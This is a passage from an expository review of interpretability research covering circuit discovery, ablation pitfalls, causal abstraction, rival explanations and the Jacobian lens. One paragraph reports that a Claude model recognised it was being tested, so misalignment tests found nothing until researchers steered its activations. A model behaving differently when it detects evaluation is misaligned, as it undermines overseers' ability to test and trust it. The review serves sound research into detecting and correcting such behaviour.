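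The lack of specificity comes partly from treating each MLP block as one part. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks, half of the model's 28. The addition circuit contained all 28. Almost any task would fail without them, and none were left for the random set meant to match the circuit. The low specificity may therefore reflect how coarse the parts were more than whether the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani also suggest that some sharing may be real, because a model may reuse general-purpose operations across tasks. Even so, a circuit made of shared operations doesn't explain what is distinctive about addition.

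In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. On the name task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A circuit built only from recurring features can therefore leave out the features that determine the answer.

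The two discovery methods also produced different circuits for the same task. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the tasks required several steps of generated text, so larger models and harder tasks might give different results.

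### The examples used for discovery

Most discovery methods score every connection on each example, average the scores and keep the highest. They return one circuit whether or not the model handles all the examples in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, in equal numbers, and used EAP-IG to find one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These were its faithfulness scores, next to those of circuits found on each task alone:

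| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit could do the other task, but the mixed circuit did both about as well as the single-task circuits, or better. Of its connections, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. The mixed circuit therefore seems to be mostly two circuits in one, but a researcher who saw only its high scores and thought the dataset contained a single task could easily have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

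The same problem can arise within one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, then tested whether circuits found on one variant worked on another. Out of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms, because when only one transfers, one mechanism may include the other.

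Rai and colleagues propose clustering examples by the connections that matter for each, before looking for circuits. This separated the deliberately mixed tasks, and it separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. On the remaining pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating every difference between circuits as a difference in mechanism. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits in five small models for copying a token from a repeated sequence. They used common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated searches on the same kind of data, but the circuits worked almost interchangeably. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of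 the circuits' performance. Testing whether circuits transfer between token groups is therefore a better way to compare mechanisms than measuring overlap. The overlap of 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP does not by itself prove that either method is wrong.

### Agreement and validity

Attributions often come as scores rather than circuits, and a score can make a precise prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

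|observed change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The tolerance ξ sets how much error is acceptable. Suppose an attribution assigns the concept "cooking" a contribution of 1.5 to the logit of "oven". Removing the concept should then lower the logit by 1.5. If the logit falls by 1.4 and the tolerance is 0.2, the attribution passes.

A test shows that an explanation is faithful only for the interventions it covers. If a prompt names Mary twice and either mention is enough to produce the output, masking just one doesn't change it. Scores of zero for both mentions correctly predict this, but adding the scores would wrongly predict that masking both also changes nothing.

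The second condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the intervention. Replacing a word with a blank or random token often fails this condition because training included no such inputs. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to avoid this problem. They trained it to restore randomly masked tokens, so a prompt with a masked word is an ordinary input. The model also has a layer of labelled concepts just before the output. The concepts' contributions, plus an unexplained remainder, add up exactly to each logit, so the predicted effect of removing a concept at that layer is exact.

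This exactness covers only the last step. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers determined that a concept was present, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. Training for interventions also doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained. For most models, researchers have to ablate parts that were never missing during training, then judge whether the result is meaningful.

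### When an ablation takes the model somewhere unfamiliar

Setting one head's output to zero can overstate how necessary that head is. A Transformer's later layers learned to process sums that include every head's output, so zeroing one may give them a vector unlike any they received in training. The model might then fail because the vector is unfamiliar, even if it did not need the head's information.

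Values from real prompts are safer but can still produce unfamiliar combinations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which normal vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. They also found that three common kinds of intervention shift vectors away from normal ones in real models. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses.

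An intervention can produce the expected answer and still support a false explanation. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes such a case, which can be illustrated with a two-coordinate vector. The first coordinate is −1 when the subject is male and 1 when she is female, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, though changing it would affect later layers. The model represents gender elsewhere.

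Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two coordinates, from a female prompt (1, 0) into a male one (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer zero, and the model outputs "she" instead of "he". The researcher would naturally conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent gender, but it never does so in a normal run.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know when an intervention had used one. The pathways were inactive on all the normal prompts. On a pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an altered vector lies from normal ones did worse than chance in every model at detecting interventions that used a planted pathway. These interventions tended to produce vectors closer to normal than those that didn't use one.

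A better check restricted later neurons to the range of values they had in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

These pathways, or at least those this check can detect, seem to be rare in ordinary use. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on subject–verb agreement. That method searches for any direction that produces the desired answer, and Liu and Chen had barred it from using the direction known to work. The risk is therefore probably greatest when researchers optimise an intervention for success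 and then cite that success as evidence.

A control can rule out the possibility that an intervention had its effect merely by disrupting the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patching one token position in Gemma 3 restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position restored none. Both patches changed the vectors by similarly small amounts, so general disruption can't explain the difference. This control would not detect a hidden pathway that exists only at the first of these two positions.

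### Testing the label

None of these tests depends on how people label the parts. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Removing the concept could change the output by exactly the predicted amount, so the attribution would pass on both agreement and validity even though the label was incomplete. Similarly, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that setting a neuron to zero can show that a model relies on it, but not that a description of the neuron is accurate.

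A description of a model's internal state can pass a test and still be inaccurate. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes the state in words and another reconstructs the state from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to recover the state. Testing whether the description is right about what the state does requires changing the state and observing how the model responds.

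A description can also predict when a feature is active but fit unrelated features equally well. The survey of sparse autoencoders therefore recommends new contrasting examples that distinguish a feature from its neighbours. For the "sports" concept, these could be texts that mention men or women but no sport, though someone would have to suspect that gender was involved before choosing them.

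## Is there only one faithful explanation?

Two different explanations can both pass every available test. If an explanation must name the algorithm the model runs, as well as the parts that matter, two researchers could propose different algorithms for the same behaviour and would need a test to decide between them. The main candidate is causal abstraction, which checks whether interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

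### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm solves this in two steps. Call the four objects A₁ to A₄:

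B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

An invented network has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer computes two numbers, p = |A₁ − A₂| and q = |A₃ − A₄|, and its output is 1 − |p − q|. The hypothesis is that p stores B₁ and q stores B₂, with 0 meaning that the pair matches.

An interchange intervention tests this hypothesis:

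1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, such as (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so both output 0.
2. Run both on a source input, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and record B₁ = 0 and p = 1.
3. Run both on the base input again, but replace B₁ in the algorithm and p in the network with the recorded values.
4. Compare the outputs. In the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ are now both 0, so C = 1. In the network, p and q are both 1, so the output is also 1.

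In the network, this is activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the result. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For p, it is 100% across all 256 combinations of base and source input.

This test can distinguish between algorithms whose outputs always match. Another algorithm could compare A₁ with A₃ to get D₁, compare A₂ with A₄ to get D₂, and output 1 if D₁ = D₂. When every input is 0 or 1, the two algorithms always give the same output. In the intervention above, A₁ and A₃ differ in both the base and the source, so D₁ is the same in both. If p stores D₁, replacing it should change nothing and the output should stay 0, but the network outputs 1. Across all 256 combinations, the alternative algorithm's accuracy is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

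More generally, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping between their states under which matching interventions have matching effects:

translate(network after intervention i) = algorithm after translate(i)

This has to hold for every intervention i that the mapping covers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't by itself show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. For that, the mapping must also assign each variable a separate part of the network, as the example did with p and q.

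Trained networks are rarely this simple. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a network trained on the pairs task. No set of neurons corresponded to B₁ or B₂, but the two-step algorithm matched the network after the researchers rotated the vector space of a hidden layer, so that each variable was a direction across many neurons. Researchers usually look for such a rotation with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust the mapping until the interventions have the predicted effects as often as possible.

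### One tiny network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They used networks small enough for an exhaustive search, which is impossible for a language model. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several formulas compute it, including these two:

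(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The formulas always give the same output but go through different intermediate results, so a network that runs one is not running the other.

Méloux and colleagues tried both usual search strategies. The first, "where then what", finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of each neuron in a circuit. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, making 45,543 across all the circuits.

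One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we count only those above 0.7. The data give us no reason to prefer either threshold, as long as we can interpret the rest of the circuit to match.

The second strategy, "what then where", starts with an algorithm and searches for a place in the network where it might run. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, assigning their intermediate gates to different sets of neurons in every way they could. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, not counting mappings contained in larger ones. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so by this test the network runs both, and at least one of them in several places.

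Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once lowered the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates had no noticeable further effect. This gives some hope that language models have fewer explanations, because they fit many tasks into the same weights.

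XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so many different explanations of these networks can fit all four. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear with scale should show why it would.

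### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can enumerate every explanation of a small group of neurons, though not of a whole language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model must first work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model begin its answer with the intermediate result ("Simba") in 26 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

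Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to make the model prefer the intermediate result. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of the right answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

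Two such subsets may carry the same information about Simba, in which case one explanation that mentions the redundancy covers both. But a researcher who found only one subset might easily describe it as the whole mechanism.

A whole circuit may also not be the only faithful explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits strongly non-unique if two of them perform a task nearly as well as the full model but share few connections. Circuits that differ in structure can still function the same way, as with the interchangeable copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small Transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

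The results in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) are less reassuring. Mahale searched for GPT-2 small's name-task circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. About half of the combinations produced a circuit. Among these, 73% of pairs led to different statements, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers.

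Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from ten connections to ten thousand. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored everything except the layers, the statements still differed 27% of the time. The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, while Mahale mostly varied the method, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Circuits found by the same method may well be versions of one mechanism, even if this isn't true across methods.

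### The same function with different scores

Attribution scores can also conflict, even for a function that everyone understands. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's value backwards through the network. At each step, it divides the value among the quantities that produced it, keeping the total the same. AttnLRP, a version for Transformers, gives half to each of two quantities that the network multiplies together.

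You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, apply this rule to x₁ · x₂ · x₃, with inputs of 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, then x₃ gets 12 and the product x₁x₂ gets 12, which splits into 6 and 6. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets the 12 instead. Leave-one-out, which sets one input at a time to zero and records the change in the output, gives the same scores in both cases:

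| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance propagation, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The order of computation differs between the first two rows, and one could argue that a faithful explanation should reflect that. But neither order makes one input twice as important as another, and the even split is a convention of the method. Leave-one-out avoids this problem because it depends only on inputs and outputs. For the same reason, it can't show how the network reached 24. Its scores also add up to 72 instead of 24.

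The order of multiplication can matter in attention too. Some simplified Transformers leave out the softmax, so they can multiply the query, key and value matrices in either order. You et al. trained small image classifiers of this kind and found that relevance scores depended on the order. The same test can't be run directly on standard attention, because it has a softmax between the two multiplications.

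You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with an older version that treats attention weights as constants, as most flow graphs do. In BERT, the older version agreed more closely with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete tokens in order of importance. So which version is more faithful depends on the test.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Rotations are a narrow class of mapping, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues drop this restriction and allow any reversible mapping of a layer's vectors. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

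1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. The vector at every layer still identifies the input exactly.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some vector that would produce it.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The invented network above fails the second condition, because p is 0 for both (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose its hidden layer also keeps copies of the four inputs, which later layers ignore. The rival algorithm, which scored 50%, can now score 100% with a mapping that reads D₁ and D₂ from the copies. To set D₁ to 1, this mapping makes the copy of A₁ equal to the copy of A₃ and changes p to whatever value gives the output that the rival predicts. Every intervention now has the predicted effect because the mapping itself computes the rival's output, although the network never uses a comparison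 between A₁ and A₃.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers could end up with such mappings in practice. They trained reversible neural networks as non-linear mappings and compared them with rotations. For a small network that solves the pairs task, rotations matched the two-step algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Alone, this result would suggest that the two comparisons exist as separate variables only in the early layers. Non-linear mappings gave no such evidence about location, because their match was nearly perfect in every layer. They also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

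In the name task, the algorithm checks which of the two names occurs again and outputs the other. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although an untrained model can't do the task. The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping had a nearly perfect score throughout training. The score for linear mappings followed the model's ability more closely and approached 100% only at the end of training.

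Two other findings make the theorem less alarming. When the researchers trained a mapping on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with different names, it failed. One algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object and then does everything else in a single step, and no mapping they trained for it scored much above 50%. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

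If researchers allow only linear mappings, they may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow every mapping, a perfect score is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled middle ground and suggest deciding case by case which mappings to allow.

### Which mappings should count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the mapping between the two is arbitrarily strange. Such a mapping still lets us control the network, at least in principle, by thinking in terms of the algorithm's variables. They argue that we could hardly ask for more if we cared only about one network on a fixed set of inputs. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains what the network does.

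We nearly always want an explanation to tell us what the model will do beyond the cases we have studied, such as with new inputs or after further training. The two algorithms for the pairs task can disagree about new inputs. Suppose we give the invented network the input (1, 0, 1, 2), although all its earlier inputs were 0s and 1s. The original algorithm predicts 1, because neither pair matches. The rival predicts 0, because A₁ equals A₃ but A₂ doesn't equal A₄. In the network, p and q are both 1, so the output is 1. The rival is wrong here, even though its mapping gave it a perfect score on the earlier inputs.

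Geiger and colleagues therefore favour mappings that follow the way the network encodes information. Linear mappings are a reasonable first guess, since later layers can easily use information stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict how a model would perform on changed versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. However, small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but they expect the right restriction on mappings to vary between systems.

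This reply explains why a perfect score is weak evidence when the mapping is complicated. It is also consistent with the failure on new names, which suggests testing every mapping on inputs that differ meaningfully from its training data. But restricting the mappings doesn't leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues assigned logic gates to particular neurons, without elaborate non-linear functions, and still found thousands of candidate explanations.

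### Choosing between explanations

The most direct way to choose among many explanations is to add criteria until one is left. Simplicity is the usual choice, but it didn't isolate a single explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in stricter causal requirements, which would make an explanation account for all of the network's states and justify anything it left out. Researchers could also agree on a standard method. In Mahale's study, fixing the evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but the statements still differed 59% of the time.

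Flow graphs already use criteria like these. Information Flow Routes always returns the same graph for a given prompt because its measure of closeness and its threshold are fixed. Two researchers who use it will agree, but only because they have made the same choices. A higher threshold gives a simpler graph, but not necessarily a more faithful one. The argument for adding criteria therefore supports reporting how a graph changes with the threshold and the measure, and placing the most trust in the edges that remain when these vary.

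Another answer is to accept several explanations. Philosophers of science often defend this view by arguing that different explanations serve different purposes or describe a system at different levels of detail. Physicists, for instance, can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this case as a sign that the evidence may never be enough to choose one explanation. But they stress that their XOR explanations had the same purpose and level of detail, so the usual reasons for accepting several don't apply.

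Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept some of this variety in their philosophical account. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where each intermediate step also closely matches the model's activations at the corresponding layer. Their ideal is the "ur-explanation", an account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They hold that there is only one for a given model and range of inputs. People may still need different explanations, because the best one for each person depends on the concepts they already have and what they want to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a safety-critical system works needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a chatbot roughly in the right direction.

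This account defines what researchers are looking for but gives them no way to tell when they have found it. To check whether a step of an explanation "closely matches" an activation vector, we need a mapping between them, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows how much the result depends on the mapping. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem aware of the general difficulty, since they argue that no method of interpretation is free of theory. They give the example of sparse autoencoders, which assume that a model's features are linear and that only a few are active at once. They also allow that a model may use concepts that people cannot understand at all, in which case the most understandable explanation could be wrong.

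On this view, two flow graphs of the same prompt can both be right. One might show attention heads and the other features, or one might measure shares of a vector and the other effects on a logit. They conflict only if they make different claims about the same thing, so anyone presenting a graph should say what its edges measure. A graph of features also depends on the assumptions of the method used to find them.

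A more practical answer is to judge explanations by what people can do with them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda describes giving up the goal of almost complete reverse-engineering of models. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a related task it can measure on current models, and tests whether a method helps with it. Researchers on the team still follow their curiosity, but aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found something that improves an objective result.

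Two cases persuaded Nanda. In the first, Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none, because the model had detected that it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference made the model behave as though it were not being tested, so the tests became informative again. The researchers did not need to know the algorithm the model uses to detect tests.

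The second case was the work of Nanda's own team on sparse autoencoders. In early 2024, the team measured how well the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations in an interpretable form. Nanda says he learned little from this, and he learned more once the team tried to use the autoencoders. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but worse than much simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

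If explanations are judged by their use, many rival explanations are harmless. When two accounts lead to the same successful repair, an engineer doesn't have to choose between them. But success in one use doesn't show which account will hold for new inputs. The two algorithms for the pairs task predicted equally well until an input had a third value. Some uses also require explanations to agree. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to document how a high-risk AI system works, and Mahale argues that such a document is worth little if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one. Mahale proposes that the most common statement should account for at least 80% to 95% of reasonable analyses, depending on how strict the regulator is. For the name task, the most common statement accounted for 41%.

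By this standard, a flow graph's value depends on what it is used for. Tracing led Yu and colleagues to a successful repair, but it didn't help Hase and colleagues choose which layer to edit. A graph that helps an engineer find a fault may not be good enough for an auditor, who needs other analysts to reach the same conclusion.

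## Can the reasoning inside the network be exposed?

Researchers may be able to find intermediate results that a network computes on the way to an answer, even if they can't settle which algorithm it runs. Questions that need two facts are a convenient test because the intermediate result appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for such results in prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where a model that works in steps must first identify Stevie Wonder. They examined the two steps separately and took the presence of both as a sign that the model had reasoned this way. A stricter test is to change the intermediate result and see whether the answer changes with it.

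### From Dallas to Sacramento

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin", which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento".

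The graph alone could not have shown that the model used Texas, because the graph's features belong to a transcoder, the second network that imitates the model's MLPs. The model might get "Austin" directly from "Dallas" and "capital", while the transcoder gets it through Texas as an intermediate step. Or the model might represent Texas only because texts about Dallas often mention it, without using it for the answer. In either case, replacing Texas with California should not make the model output the capital of California.

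"Sacramento" is also much better evidence than a drop in the probability of "Austin" would have been. Almost any damage to the network could cause such a drop, but damage is unlikely to produce the one city that the hypothesis predicts. Nothing in the prompt refers to California, so the network must have used the state that the researchers inserted to produce the name of the capital.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld point out that the swap reduces the dependence on the transcoder but doesn't remove it. The answer comes from the original model, so a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that never appear. But the features that the researchers suppressed and inserted still come from the transcoder. Developers judge a transcoder by how closely its outputs match the original's, and two different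 mechanisms with the same outputs would pass equally well.

The swap therefore shows that something in the original model acts as a record of the state. It doesn't show that the model has a single "Texas" component that matches the feature, or that it combines Texas with "capital" as the graph's edges indicate. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, so researchers can check only a limited number of prompts.

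### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to find the words that an internal vector makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. The method needs no replacement model. It refines the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues used to decode intermediate vectors with the model's output matrix. The logit lens works reasonably well in late layers, but earlier layers may store the same concept along different directions.

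To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues measure how small changes in an earlier layer affect the final one. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of a tiny change in one number of the earlier vector. The researchers computed Jacobians on a thousand prompts and averaged them:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. This gives one matrix per layer.

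The averaging matters because a concept can have different effects in different prompts. In a question about legs, a vector for "spider" may make the model more likely to say "8". Averaging over a thousand varied prompts should mostly remove such effects, leaving the vector's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

To read a vector h, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

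lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

U is the output matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before U. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose vectors have only two coordinates, and U takes the score for "spider" from the first and the score for "ant" from the second. If a middle layer contains h = (1, 3), the logit lens ranks "ant" first. But if J(ℓ) swaps the two coordinates, J(ℓ)h is (3, 1) and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first. In that layer, the second coordinate leads the model to output "spider".

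Each token therefore has its own direction in each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any vector. The researchers limit the J-space to vectors that combine only a few J-lens vectors (usually no more than 25) with nonnegative weights. The J-space component of a vector is the closest such combination, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

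This component accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's internal vectors. Its content is coherent mainly from just over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists posit in the brain, but the experiments on reasoning don't depend on that comparison.

### Changing an unspoken step

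When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout from its middle layers includes "spider", a word the model never writes. To test whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the residual stream contained. They then swapped the two amounts at every position and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

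They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing each middle fact with a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer then fitted the new fact 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the middle fact, here the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model represented the animal before the number. This matters because the swaps would be weaker evidence if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8". Swapping the animals would then indirectly swap the answers, and both swaps should work at the same depth.

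The model might also keep the same fact elsewhere, with the J-space holding only one copy. To check, the researchers built a vector for each middle fact without using the lens. They averaged the model's internal vectors over prompts that imply the fact in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the facts. Only 10% to 15% of the resulting vector's variance typically lay in the J-space. On 90 questions, they swapped different parts of these vectors:

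| What the researchers swapped | How often the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The part of the constructed vector in the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the fact's J-space values held at normal | 6% |

The part outside the J-space was much larger but had less effect on the answer, and most of that effect went through the J-space. Methods such as Information Flow Routes, which rank vectors by how much of a sum they make up, may therefore misjudge which vectors affect the answer most.

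Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 without writing any intermediate steps. In the lens readout, 21 reached the top first, followed by 42 several layers later and 49 near the end of the network. Activation patching showed that the answer depended on the same layers. The lens showed the intermediate values in the order the calculation requires, but not how the model doubled 21.

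When a model plans ahead, the readout can also show a word it hasn't written yet. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the readout showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model had been using the planned rhyme to choose earlier words.

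If later steps use the intermediate fact as a value, the same swap should work for different questions. Replacing France with China made the model give China's capital, language and continent when the prompts were about France. This test resembles the interchange interventions of causal abstraction, because the hypothesis predicts a particular new answer to each question.

Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present. It also worked poorly on number words, either because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space or because its vectors for them don't match the lens's.

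### Concepts that are present but unused

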